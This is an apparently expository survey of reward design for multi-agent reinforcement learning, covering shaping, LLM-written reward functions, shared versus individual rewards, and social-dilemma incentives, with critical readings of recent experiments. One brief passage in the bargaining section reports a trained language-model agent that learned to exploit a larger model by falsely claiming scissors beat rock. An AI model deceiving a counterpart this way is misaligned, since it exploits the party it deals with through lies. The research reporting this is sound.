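A guidance reward found by search can change which behaviour is optimal, whereas potential shaping can't when there is only one agent. A similar guarantee holds for several agents. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, credit Devlin and Kudenko with showing in 2011 that potential shaping preserves the Nash equilibria of a Markov game. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent can raise its own return by changing only its own policy. Shaping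 adds −Φᵢ(s₀) to agent i's return whatever the agents do, so a change of policy that didn't raise the agent's return before shaping doesn't raise it afterwards.

The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents will reach. The two robots with the sofa share a reward of 10 if both lift it, −5 if only one tries and 0 if neither does. It is an equilibrium for both to lift the sofa or for both to leave it. If a robot expects the other to lift with probability p, its expected reward is 15p − 5 for lifting and −5p for leaving, so it should lift only if p is above 1/4. An early bonus for taking hold of the sofa, which shaping later cancels, could raise p above 1/4 while the robots are still learning. A bonus for staying near the charger could keep p below 1/4. Both bonuses preserve both equilibria, but the robots may end up with a reward of 10 under the first and 0 under the second.

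### Rewards written by language models

Someone still has to choose the potential, or the features of a more general bonus. Urgun and Gungor used a language model for this. It wrote short programs that calculated a bonus for each agent, which the system added to the shared team reward. The task was Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook soup together and earn a reward of 20 for each delivery. In each of two rounds, the language model proposed four programs. The system trained new agents with every valid program and selected the best program by team reward alone. It then gave the language model the scores, along with measures such as how evenly the bonuses were divided between the agents.

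| Kitchen layout | Team reward only | Best of round 1 | Best of round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 | 180 | 188 |
| Forced Coordination (agents must hand over ingredients) | 32 | 55 | 103 |
| Coordination Ring (a circular corridor) | 13 | 102 | 153 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 | 322 | 381 |

The largest relative gains were in the two layouts where agents with only the team reward scored lowest. Part of the improvement may be luck, since each selected program was the best of up to four training runs and the reported spread covers only evaluation episodes. One figure for the Coordination Ring seems wrong. Urgun and Gungor give 0.15 deliveries for the agents with only the team reward, but a return of 13 corresponds to 0.65 deliveries.

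The experiment shows that bonuses for intermediate progress can help and that a language model can write them. Urgun and Gungor didn't compare the model's bonuses with ones written by a person, or test whether the two agents needed different bonuses.

Su, Sun and Yu (2026) go much further in *The End of Reward Engineering*, arguing that writing rewards by hand for teams of agents is becoming obsolete. Designers would instead describe the goal in ordinary language and let a language model turn it into a reward. Their strongest evidence is Eureka, a system in which GPT-4 wrote rewards for 29 simulated robotics tasks. Its rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%.

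But Eureka's results are mainly for single agents, and Su and colleagues acknowledge that direct demonstrations with several agents are still limited. They propose five experiments to test their claims, including one with up to 50 agents, but have not run them. They also note that an instruction such as "agents should cooperate" could mean sharing resources, staying out of each other's way or actively helping. The claim that reward engineering is ending is still a forecast, and the Overcooked results support only a modest part of it.

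### Learned bonuses without a view of the team

Urgun and Gungor trained their agents with MAPPO, a version of PPO whose critic uses information about the whole team. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping*, Akella (2025) asked whether agents could learn useful bonuses without any central component. Three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding. In one system, each agent had a small neural network that calculated a bonus from that agent's observations. Akella compared this system with independent PPO and with MAPPO over 5,000 episodes of 25 steps, using three random seeds.

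| System | Reported reward | Landmarks covered, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 1.92 | 0.27 |
| Independent PPO | −23.19 | 0.96 |
| Independent PPO with learned bonuses | −24.20 | 0.89 |

Akella concludes that coordination requires central training, but MAPPO's lead is hard to interpret. The environment's own reward only subtracts distances and collision penalties, so it can't exceed 0. MAPPO's score of 1.92 must therefore include the hand-written bonuses for approaching and covering landmarks, yet its agents covered the fewest landmarks.

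The comparison between the two independent systems is more useful. The learned bonuses brought no measurable benefit (p = 0.421), but this is one task with very few runs. The way the networks learned may also explain this result. In Akella's objective, each agent maximises the environment's reward plus its own learned bonus, so a network can raise the total by producing larger bonuses without improving the agent's behaviour. Sorg and colleagues avoid this problem by using only the evaluation reward to adjust the guidance reward. Liu and colleagues' agents separately learned useful rewards this way, although they could see the full state and had a perfect model of the environment.

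### Where the evaluation reward comes from

All the successful searches needed a correct score to maximise. Singh and colleagues counted meals, Urgun and Gungor counted soups, and Liu and colleagues explicitly assume that the team's objective is known. Nobody has such a score for considerate driving. The search can find a reward that helps a limited agent pursue a goal, but the designer still has to choose the goal.

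A designer could first infer the evaluation reward from demonstrations or comparisons and then search for a guidance reward. But a search over thousands of rewards is a powerful optimiser, and it may select the one that leads agents to best exploit errors in the inferred evaluation reward. The same applies if a language model provides the evaluation reward. Su and colleagues describe a system called CARD, in which a language model judges whether the agents' behaviour matches the stated goal. This automates the search, but it makes the language model's judgement, including its mistakes, the evaluation reward.

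Inference can also recover the guidance reward when the evaluation reward is the one wanted. Someone who watched the agent with the food and water, and inferred its guidance reward perfectly, would conclude that it dislikes thirst, even though the evaluation reward counts only meals. If a robot adopted the inferred reward in a place where thirst didn't prevent eating, it would waste time fetching water. Inverse reward design partly avoids this by having the robot infer which evaluation rewards would make the designer's choice of guidance reward sensible, which is the optimal reward problem in reverse.

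## Shared and individual rewards compared on the same tasks

When Liu and colleagues let two agents learn guidance rewards, separate rewards worked better in one task and a common reward worked better in the other. Experiments that compare hand-written shared and individual rewards on the same task also disagree about which works better. Differences in tasks and algorithms explain part of the disagreement, but several experiments also changed more than the reward.

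### Foraging

In an early study, Tucker Balch's *Reward and Diversity in Multirobot Foraging* (1999) compared three rewards for teams of robots that used Q-learning to learn to collect and deliver objects. The robots received a global reward shared by the whole team, a local reward for their own performance, or a shaped reward for sensible actions along the way. The local and shaped rewards gave the best performance and the least diverse behaviour. This makes sense because each robot can do the whole job alone, so its own deliveries are a good measure of what it adds, and the team doesn't need separate roles.

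Level-based foraging is a less simple task, in which players on a grid have skill levels and can pick up an item only if the levels of the players next to it add up to at least the item's level. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Energy Coordination in Demand Response Methods* (Atrazhev, 2023) includes a study of this game by Atrazhev and Petr Musilek. One of the game's standard scenarios has two players and three items on an 8 × 8 grid. They tested both joint and individual rewards, varied game length from 25 to 50 steps, and trained each algorithm with ten random seeds after tuning its settings.

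QMIX and MAPPO learned better policies with individual rewards than with shared rewards, while VDN and MAA2C learned worse ones. QMIX and VDN both learn a joint value from the agents' separate values, and MAPPO and MAA2C both use a central critic, so the type of algorithm doesn't predict which reward suits it.

Atrazhev attributes the difference to the greater variance of individual rewards, which some algorithms could use but which disrupted others. This is compatible with the example of the fifty cleaning robots, in which the shared reward was the noisy one, if the shared reward is an average, because averaging reduces one robot's effect on the reward more than it reduces the noise. Averaging over fifty robots cuts the standard deviation by a factor of seven, from 2 to 0.28, but it cuts the effect of one robot's better cleaning method by a factor of fifty, from 1 to 0.02.

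Atrazhev suggests that the choice may be a trade-off between bias and variance. But an individual reward can introduce its own bias. Under the game's usual rules, players who pick up an item together split its reward in proportion to their levels. A player who joins a teammate that could have managed alone takes part of the reward but adds nothing to the total, so the individual reward is not factored.

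Two of the algorithms gave the opposite result on a second task, CityLearn, a simulation in which agents control batteries in a district of buildings. MAPPO did better with joint rewards, and MAA2C with individual rewards was the best system on several measures, including peak demand. The effect of the reward therefore depends on both the algorithm and the task, so a result for one algorithm on one task is weak evidence about either reward in general.

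### Drones on larger grids

Individual rewards outperform shared ones most clearly in *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (Li and Li, 2026). Drones fly from a base to tasks, such as inspecting wind turbines, at random points on a grid. Each task takes one to five steps of work, and several drones can share it. A mission succeeds if the drones finish every task within 600 steps and all have enough charge to return. There are as many drones as tasks, and each drone learns with its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates action values.

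Under the individual reward, the drones act one after another within each time step, and each receives

reduction in the total work remaining that its own action caused

When the drones have finished all the tasks, each drone also gets a bonus for its remaining battery if every drone can return, or a penalty if any cannot. Under the shared reward, all drones receive the same reward value.

On a 5 × 5 grid with 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 drones, the two rewards led to similar success rates, which approached 100% with ten drones. The individual reward needed fewer steps in all five cases. The difference was largest with six and eight drones and smaller with ten. Li and Li explain that when tasks are close together, drones find them easily under either reward.

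They then enlarged the grid and kept tasks on about 40% of its points:

| Grid | Drones | Individual reward | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 10 | Success near 100% | Success near 100% |
| 6 × 6 to 8 × 8 | 15 to 26 | Success stays near 100%, steps rise slowly | Success drops sharply, steps approach the limit |

The drones with a shared reward could not learn a good policy on the largest grids. Li and Li attribute this to credit assignment. Each drone still acted at random 15% of the time at the end of training. With ten drones, the chance that none of them acted at random at a given step was 20%. With 26 drones it was about 1.5%, so the shared reward a drone received almost always reflected another drone's random move.

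The comparison has two weaknesses. Li and Li chose the training settings by testing the individual reward with four drones, then used the same settings for the shared reward, which might have needed different ones. They also took the shared reward from their earlier system without restating its formula, so the two rewards may differ in more than who receives them.

The individual reward is not factored here either. The total work in a mission is fixed, so if a drone does the last step of a task just before a teammate would have done it, the drone gains 1 and the team gains nothing. The drones in effect compete for work, but this did no obvious harm, probably because a drone that hurries to the nearest unfinished task usually also helps the team finish sooner. The result might have been different for a task that needed two drones to hold something in place.

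### How many agents should share a reward?

A designer can also let small groups share a reward. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023) studied agents that learn separately but each receive the average of their team's individual rewards. They argue that sharing has a benefit as well as a drawback.

Radke and colleagues' simplest environment has two rooms. Visiting the first earns nothing but makes a reward available in the second. An agent on its own has to learn that visiting the first room leads to a reward later. If a teammate is already collecting rewards in the second room, the visitor immediately gets a share. Radke and colleagues prove that in some environments, an agent is more likely to get this immediate reward on a larger team. If each teammate is in the second room a quarter of the time, independently of the others,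 the chance that at least one is there is 25% in a team of two and 68% in a team of five.

The drawback of larger teams is the dilution described above. An agent that collects a reward of 1 raises its own reward by 0.5 in a team of two, but by only about 0.06 in a team of sixteen. Radke and colleagues prove that as the team grows without limit, the average reward converges to a constant and carries no information about what any agent did. The best team size is therefore intermediate, but the theorems don't give its value.

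They looked for it in several environments, including these three:

| Environment | Algorithm | Agent alone | Best team sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, two of them useless | Q-learning | 25.2% of the best possible reward | 66.5% with two agents, diminishing returns beyond |
| Cleanup: apples grow only if someone cleans a river | PPO | Less than with one teammate | Two or four |
| Neural MMO: agents need both food and water | PPO | No reward | Two to four |

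In Cleanup, the teams of two and four divided the work evenly between cleaning and picking. In the team of four, the two cleaners cleaned different parts of the river. In the team of six, three agents cleaned, but two of them mostly cleaned the same stretch, which produced few extra apples. Policies also became more random as teams grew beyond two, which suggests that roles became harder to learn.

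However, each run contained only one team, so adding a teammate also added an agent to the environment. Six agents may be too many to share a reward, or the orchard may be too small for six agents. If apples are limited, the average reward falls as agents join, even when all of them behave perfectly. The four-room results avoid this problem because Radke and colleagues compared each team with the best it could have done. A fairer test in Cleanup would keep six agents and compare one team of six with three teams of two and with six individual rewards.

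### Removing one agent from a radiology report

In the drone task, a designer can measure each agent's contribution directly from the work remaining. This is much harder when agents write a text together. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, Baba, Kishikawa and Kodera (2026) trained four agents to describe chest X-rays. Three describe the left, right and central regions, and the fourth combines their drafts into a report. Each agent is a separately trained copy of MedGemma-4B, a medical model with 4 billion parameters.

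Under the shared reward, every agent learned from the score of the final report. This score added up the accuracy of the diagnoses, the agreement on clinical facts and their relations, and the overlap in wording with a radiologist's report. For comparison, Baba and colleagues gave each regional agent a counterfactual reward:

score of the report − score of a new report written without this agent's draft

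The fourth agent kept the shared reward. Each cell below gives the result on MIMIC-CXR, the training dataset, and then on IU X-ray, a different dataset. RadGraph measures agreement on clinical facts, CheXbert measures agreement on diagnoses, and GREEN uses a language model to score clinical correctness.

| Training | RadGraph | CheXbert | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.299 / 0.358 | 0.502 / 0.495 | 0.377 / 0.629 |
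| Four agents, counterfactual reward | 0.292 / 0.349 | 0.518 / 0.478 | 0.369 / 0.614 |
| Four agents, shared reward | 0.316 / 0.365 | 0.556 / 0.516 | 0.398 / 0.659 |

The counterfactual reward did slightly worse than the shared one on all six measures, and worse than a single trained agent on five. Baba and colleagues attribute this to the missing draft. The fourth agent always has a draft in normal use, so the new report, written without one, reflects how well the agent handles an unfamiliar situation as well as the value of the draft.

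That explanation seems incomplete. If the regional agents write their drafts separately, the score without an agent's draft doesn't depend on what that agent wrote. The counterfactual reward is then factored, and subtracting that score leaves the average direction of learning roughly unchanged, however strange the report written without the draft is. The training method also rescales the rewards, which could change how much each X-ray counts. The subtraction can still add noise. If both scores vary equally from one attempt to the next, their difference is less noisy than the original score only when their correlation is above one half. The correlation may not be that high when the fourth agent has to write the report again from an incomplete set of drafts. The tool-using team trained with SHARP had the same difficulty, although individual credit led to modest gains there.

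The shared reward also didn't stop the agents from specialising. On MIMIC-CXR, the left agent's draft scored 0.214 for facts about the left side and 0.011 for the right. The right agent scored 0.257 on its own side and 0.001 on the other. Their instructions had already assigned them these regions, so the reward only had to improve existing roles. With four agents and a single round of writing, a shared reward also obscures each agent's contribution much less than in a mission with 26 drones.

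### Using both rewards

A designer can add individual and shared rewards together, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) warn in *Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that this changes the goal. Football players rewarded for tackles and passes may learn to prioritize these over winning. The designer also has to tune how much each reward counts. And if the system pools everyone's rewards and divides them equally, one player's penalty for running off the pitch disturbs what the others learn.

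Their method, IRAT, gives each agent two policies. The individual policy learns from the agent's own frequent rewards and does all the acting during training. The team policy learns from the rare team reward, using the experience that the individual policy collects, with a correction for the fact that another policy chose the actions. Each policy also has a penalty for differing from the other:

individual policy: maximise individual reward − α × KL(team policy, individual policy)
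team policy: maximise team reward − β × KL(individual policy, team policy)

At first β is large and α is small, so the team policy copies basic skills from the individual policy. During training β shrinks and α grows, which pulls the individual policy towards behaviour that benefits the team. After training, the agents use only the team policy.

IRAT also adjusts single updates to the individual policy. Suppose that in some situation this policy shoots at goal 60% of the time and the team policy 30%. If the individual reward favours shooting more, the update would widen the gap, so IRAT shrinks the update. If the individual reward favours shooting less, IRAT uses the larger of two possible updates.

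Wang and colleagues tested IRAT on simulated particles, walking robots and football. They compared it with learning from either reward alone, adding the two, switching between them halfway, and two ways of combining the updates. They report that IRAT significantly outperformed these methods, even when the individual rewards were misleading or conflicted with the team's. An individual reward can therefore help a team without being factored, if it guides exploration and the final policy is optimized for the team reward.

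For teams of language models, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger-MAS*, use the simple sum. Agent i's reward at turn t is

α × team reward + local reward of agent i

with α = 1, which they did not tune. When a coder and a tester write a program together, the team reward is the share of a hidden set of tests that the program passes. The coder's local reward is 0.1 if the code builds, 0.1 if it runs, and 0.8 times the same share. A working program that passes 60% of the tests therefore earns the coder 0.6 + 0.68 = 1.28. For the coder, the two parts measure nearly the same thing.

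The tester's local reward depends mainly on whether a correct reference program passes its tests. Tests that any program would pass also meet this standard, so this part of the reward is not factored by itself. Zhao and colleagues also list a score for catching planted bugs, which would discourage such tests.

The system compares four candidate responses that the same agent wrote at the same turn, after the same conversation. The teammates' earlier actions are identical for all four and cancel out, which solves part of the credit assignment problem without an individual reward. In a path-planning task with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, a team trained this way succeeded in 96% of cases when the agents shared one set of weights, compared with 82% for a team whose training ignored these groupings. Two agents that trained alone and then worked together reached 16%. These comparisons vary the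 training but not the rewards, so they support joint training but don't show whether the mixture of rewards is better than either reward alone.

Local rewards also take work to design. The path planner receives most of its local reward for moves that lie on a shortest path, which requires a program that can already find the shortest paths. Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) object in *MAS-OPD* that designers have to rewrite such rewards whenever the task, the roles or the rules of interaction change. They instead have a larger language model score every token an agent writes, given the agent's role. With 4-billion-parameter agents, this raised the score on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench to 32.1%, compared with 28.2% for a team trained by reinforcement learning. But the larger model also contributes its own knowledge, so the gain can't be attributed to better credit assignment alone.

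### What an experiment would have to separate

Several properties of the task could explain why the results differ. The experiments varied some of them, but rarely one at a time.

| Possible explanation | Closest comparison | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| More agents favour individual rewards | 10 to 26 drones | Size of the grid |
| Sharing works only in small groups | Different team sizes in Cleanup | Number of agents using the same river and apples |
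| Rare rewards favour individual rewards | 2 to 10 tasks on one grid | Number of drones |
| Individual rewards fail when contributions are hard to separate | None within a single task | – |
| Individual rewards fail when they are not factored | Helpful and misleading rewards in the tests of IRAT | How the individual and team rewards relate in each scenario |
| The algorithm decides | Four algorithms in level-based foraging | Nothing by design |

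Only the algorithm's effect has been tested directly, and its direction reversed in the battery task. The number of agents is a plausible cause, but on the small grid the individual reward's lead shrank when the team grew from eight to ten drones, which doesn't fit a simple rule. Bagnell and Ng's bound doesn't explain the failure with 26 drones either, because it requires only about two trials for a team of that size. Noise from teammates, unsuitable training settings or the larger grid are more likely causes. The idea that separable contributions matter is based on comparing drones with radiology reports, which differ in almost every other way.

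Experiments in the drone simulator could settle much of this, because it allows different numbers of drones and tasks. An experimenter could keep the 8 × 8 grid and its 26 tasks, vary the number of drones from 4 to 26, and compare three rewards: the team's progress, the drone's own progress, and a difference reward. Each would need its own tuning and many random seeds. If noise from teammates is the problem, both individual rewards should beat the shared one by a margin that grows with the number of drones. If competition for tasks also hurts performance, the difference reward should beat the drone's own progress. Giving all rewards at the end of the mission in half of the runs would show how much the results depend on reward frequency.

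An easier test for the radiology agents would be to write each counterfactual report several times and average the scores. If noise caused the poor result, averaging should close at least part of the gap. Training the fourth agent with some drafts left out at random would test the explanation that Baba and colleagues prefer.

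## When agents have conflicting interests

Nobody can simply impose a team reward on agents that belong to different owners, such as the neighbours' robots in the shared hallway or two companies' negotiating agents. If the owners can't or won't fully merge their interests, how much weight does each agent need to give to the other side's interests?

### Weighing the other player's payoff

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A self-interested player does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both players get more if both cooperate than if both defect.

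Now let each player weight its own payoff by s and the other's by 1 − s. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5s, so cooperating is at least as good when s is at most 0.6. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5(1 − s) and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is at least as good when s is at most 0.8.

| Weight on own payoff | Against a cooperator: cooperate / defect | Against a defector: cooperate / defect | Best choice |
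|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 / 5 | 0 / 1 | Defect |
| 0.7 | 3 / 3.5 | 1.5 / 1 | The opposite of the other player's choice |
| 0.5 | 3 / 2.5 | 2.5 / 1 | Cooperate |

From 0.6 down, cooperation is dominant, which means that it is the best choice whatever the other player does (at exactly 0.6 it ties with defecting against a cooperator). A weight of 0.5 has the same effect as a team reward, so the players can keep some preference for themselves and still cooperate. (The next section covers how to estimate such a weight from behaviour.)

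### The smallest share that works

Owners can get the same effect by agreeing to hand over a fraction 1 − s of whatever their agents earn. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, call the largest s that resolves a dilemma this way its self-interest level. Their example, a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, has a level of 3/4. For the two robots in the hallway the level is 2/3, so each household would pass on a third of its gains and losses.

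With n players who divide what they hand over equally, player i ends up with

s × own reward + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × sum of the others' rewards

At s = 1/n, everyone receives the group's average. Larger groups generally have to share more. Suppose a player gains 1 by defecting, while cooperating gives the others 3 in total. A player who cooperates gives up s and gets back 3(1 − s)/(n − 1), so cooperating is at least as good as defecting when s is at most 3/(n + 2). This limit is 0.75 for two players, 0.25 for ten and about 0.06 for fifty.

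Directing the transfers to the right players can avoid this. If each player's cooperation benefits only one neighbour, that neighbour can provide the whole incentive, and everyone can keep 3/4 of their reward however large the group is. Willis and colleagues find the best arrangement with a linear programme. The number of constraints grows exponentially with the number of players, and the computation time on a laptop roughly tripled with each extra player, reaching 86 seconds for 17 players.

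The method requires a currency that all the players value equally and a binding agreement, which some players may refuse to sign. In games where it is best to defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector, a player who expects the other to cooperate anyway has no reason to give anything away.

The method also does not guarantee a fair division. In one of Willis and colleagues' examples, the first player's payoffs are three times the second's. The transfers that resolve the dilemma raise the first player's result from 3 to 6 and the second's from 1 to 6. Both gain, but the first player could reasonably ask for more.

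### Dilemmas that unfold over time

Catching too many fish or neglecting a shared river takes many small decisions, and none of them is simply "cooperate" or "defect". Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, therefore apply these labels to whole policies. A Markov game is a sequential social dilemma if it has cooperating and defecting policies whose long-run payoffs meet four conditions:

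1. Mutual cooperation pays more than mutual defection.
2. Mutual cooperation pays more than cooperating with a defector.
3. Mutual cooperation pays more than an even chance of exploiting the other player or being exploited.
4. Defecting pays more than cooperating against a cooperator (greed), against a defector (fear), or against both.

In the Gathering game, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes a rival after two hits. Hitting a rival earns no direct reward. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often when apples were scarce or when the beam removed rivals for longer. In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt the same prey, and both receive a reward if they are close to it when it is caught. They hunted together more when the reward for a joint capture was larger.

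Leibo and colleagues studied two games in which the payoffs of the learned policies form a prisoner's dilemma. They found a factor that promoted cooperation in one game and discouraged it in the other, so a table of payoffs isn't enough to predict whether learning agents will cooperate.

Two other games, Cleanup and Harvest, have become standard tests. Cleanup is the game with the river and the apples in which Radke and colleagues compared team sizes. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples. In the version used in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), an apple grows back in 20 steps on average if at least three others are nearby, in 200 if only one is, and never if none are. An agent that takes the last apple in a patch gains a reward of 1, but no apples grow there again for any agent.

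Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, measured how much sharing these games need. They first trained seven agents, each with its own network, on their individual rewards, then lowered s in steps and continued training. The table shows the group's average total reward.

| Share of own reward kept | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
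| Harvest | 295 | 540 | 510 | 524 |
| Cleanup | 3,646 | 4,173 | 4,613 | 4,289 |

The estimated self-interest level is between 0.29 and 0.33 for Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Cleanup. At 0.29, an agent's own apples still count 2.5 times as much as those of any one other agent. In one Cleanup run, an agent spent all its time cleaning and got its reward entirely from its share of the other agents' apples.

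A full team reward corresponds to s = 1/7, or about 0.14. When Willis and colleagues trained new teams, the self-interest level gave better results than the team reward in both games, though each setting had only five runs. They suggest that a larger personal stake makes credit assignment easier and discourages lazy agents, which fits the problems with shared rewards described earlier.

In a third game, agents could eat mushrooms that rewarded only themselves or mushrooms that rewarded everyone, and eating either kind made more of it grow. This game was not a dilemma, because even a selfish agent did better over time by eating the shared kind, as others then ate more of them too. PPO usually missed this delayed benefit, so the agents looked selfish when they had failed to learn what was in their own interest. Sharing rewards slightly reduced the total.

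### Built-in guilt and envy

Economists have explained some human cooperation by a dislike of unequal results. Hughes and colleagues gave learning agents the same preference. With N agents, agent i maximises

rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where the sums run over the other agents. The α term penalises an agent for having less than others, loosely called envy, and the β term penalises it for having more, loosely called guilt. Agents rarely pick apples at the same moment, so the comparison uses a decaying total of each agent's recent rewards.

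In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player with β = 0.5 values defecting against a cooperator at 5 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so it prefers to cooperate and get 3. It still defects against a defector, because cooperating would give it at most 0. Guilt therefore makes mutual cooperation stable, but it doesn't make cooperation a dominant strategy.

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents. Ordinary agents did poorly in both games. In Cleanup, envy didn't help, but guilt worked well, and two of the five agents consistently cleaned the river. Cleaning makes more apples grow for the others, so it quickly reduces the gap that causes the penalty.

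In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but one envious agent was enough to protect the apples. An agent could fine another, which reduced its own reward by 1 and the target's by 50, and the envious agent fined those that picked too many apples. When the researchers delayed the extra penalties, the benefit disappeared. This suggests the penalties work partly by giving an immediate signal of harm that would otherwise appear much later.

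Both preferences have drawbacks. The fines in Harvest destroyed much of what the group had gained. Agents with guilt are easy to exploit, so guilt worked only if most of the group had it. An owner who cares only about their own result would also have little reason to build guilt into an agent that will meet others without it.

### Agents that learn to pay

In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) let agents change each other's rewards. In their simplest game, one agent can pull a lever to open a door, for a reward of -1, and the other can then leave, for a reward of 10. Agents that learn only from their own rewards never get a positive reward. If the second agent transfers 2 of its reward to the first for pulling the lever, the first ends up with 1 and the second with 8.

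An agent could treat paying as one more action, but it would struggle to learn when to pay. The recipient changes its behaviour only after many learning updates, usually spread over several episodes, so the payer sees no benefit in the episode in which it pays. Yang and colleagues instead give each agent a separate incentive function, a neural network that sees what the others do and sets a payment for each. Training repeats four steps:

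1. The agents play an episode and receive payments along with their ordinary rewards.
2. Each recipient updates its policy to increase its total reward.
3. The agents play another episode with the new policies.
4. Each payer adjusts its incentive function to increase its own ordinary reward in the second episode, minus a cost for the payments it made in the first.

To adjust the reward it gives another agent, each agent multiplies the effect of that reward on the recipient's new policy by the effect of the new policy on the giver's own reward. Sorg and colleagues used the same structure to adjust an agent's own guidance reward, whereas here each agent adjusts part of the others' guidance rewards.

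Yang and colleagues prove that two such agents using exact gradients converge to mutual cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In experiments, the agents consistently found the best outcome in the lever game and a nearly optimal division of labour in Cleanup.

The method relies on the payer knowing or being able to model how the others learn. A recipient that understood the arrangement might refuse to pull the lever until the payment rose from 2 to 9. The cost of paying is also an adjustable multiple of the amount paid. If the multiple is below 1, the payer loses less than the recipient gains, which owners could not reproduce with real money.

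### Binding contracts

*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) studies contracts in which learning agents agree in advance on payments that depend on what they do. In reward exchange, by contrast, an agent gives away a fixed share of all its reward.

Suppose the two players in the prisoner's dilemma agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator pays the other 2.5. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 2.5, less than the 3 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector also yields 2.5, more than the 1 from defecting. So cooperation is dominant, and when both players cooperate, neither pays. Any payment above 2 would work.

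Willis and colleagues object that such contracts take a lot of work to write. In a long game, the parties must specify payments for every combination of actions in every state, whereas a fixed share requires a single agreement. With a contract about actions, someone must also verify those actions, for example by checking whether an agent cleaned the river. A fixed share avoids this but still needs a way to verify earnings and enforce the transfer. Courts could enforce it, as could smart contracts, which are programs that pay automatically once agreed conditions are met.

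### Language models in a bargaining game

Sharing all rewards removes the conflict between agents, but it gives each agent less reason to contribute, which is the same free-riding problem seen in teams with one objective. It also leaves agents open to exploitation by outsiders who don't share. Keeping some self-interest protects an agent, but cooperation then depends on contracts, punishment or reciprocity. Su and colleagues add that hand-tuned weights on individual and collective rewards often fail when the mix of agents changes.

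Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues tested this with language models in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025). In their game, Trust-and-Split, two players repeatedly divide ten coins. Each player draws a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players each send one message, then state how many coins they want. If their requests total more than ten, the coins are split in proportion to the requests.

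If the player with the winning hand always takes all ten coins, each player averages 50 a round. If both always ask for everything, they get five coins each and average 27.5. Piche and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters in three ways. The greedy agents learned from their own reward and the sharing agents from the sum of both rewards. The third kind used a method called Advantage Alignment, in which an agent's credit for an action is

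own advantage now + w × other's advantage now × own advantages so far

An advantage measures how much better things went than expected. Later advantages count for more in the last factor, and w is a positive constant. Suppose leaving the coins to the other player leaves an agent 1 worse off and the other player 4 better off, and w is 0.5. If the agent's past advantages add up to +2, its credit for giving is −1 + 0.5 × 4 × 2 = 3, so training encourages it to give. If they add up to −2, its credit is −5 and training discourages giving, so the agent learns to reciprocate.

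The table shows the average reward per round for the agent named in each row. Bold marks the best result against each opponent.

| Agent | Against greedy | Against sharing | Against reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | **27.5** | **50.6** | 30.0 |
| Sharing | 17.5 | 49.9 | 37.1 |
| Reciprocal | 26.2 | 44.9 | **41.6** |

Two sharing agents do best as a pair, but either owner can make a slight gain of 0.7 by secretly switching to a greedy agent, and the other owner then loses more than 32. Reciprocity offers protection with little loss. Compared with a greedy agent, a reciprocal agent earns 1.3 less against a greedy opponent and 11.6 more against a reciprocal one. If all opponents were either greedy or reciprocal, these averages imply that the reciprocal agent would earn more overall once about a tenth of them were reciprocal. But two reciprocal agents still earn about 8 less each than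 two sharing agents, so a binding agreement to share would be worthwhile.

Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all came to play greedily in this game and two others when they trained on their own rewards. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands and then asked for all the coins.

Piche and colleagues also trained new agents against opponents that no longer learned. One learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort. The new agent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this. Another learned to cooperate with a reciprocal agent.

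The training was not reliable, however. Two of eight runs ended in greedy play, which may account for part of the gap between reciprocal and sharing agents. With the same settings, all three runs on Olmo 3, a model from another family, broke down and produced malformed text. All the games had only two players, so the results don't show whether reciprocity would survive in a group, where punishing one defector may also hurt everyone else.

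Advantage Alignment also needs the other agent's rewards, but only during training. The agent's owner can supply them by training it against copies of itself, though the owner must first know roughly what the real counterpart wants.

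## Inferring rewards from the behaviour of groups

An observer watching strangers work together has to infer whether they share a reward, whereas a designer who sets the agents' rewards already knows. For example, two people carrying a table to a van may each want their own pay, or they may care about the job as a whole. Anyone who joins them or builds a robot to help them needs to know which, because it affects what the pair will do when their interests differ.

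### When selfishness looks like teamwork

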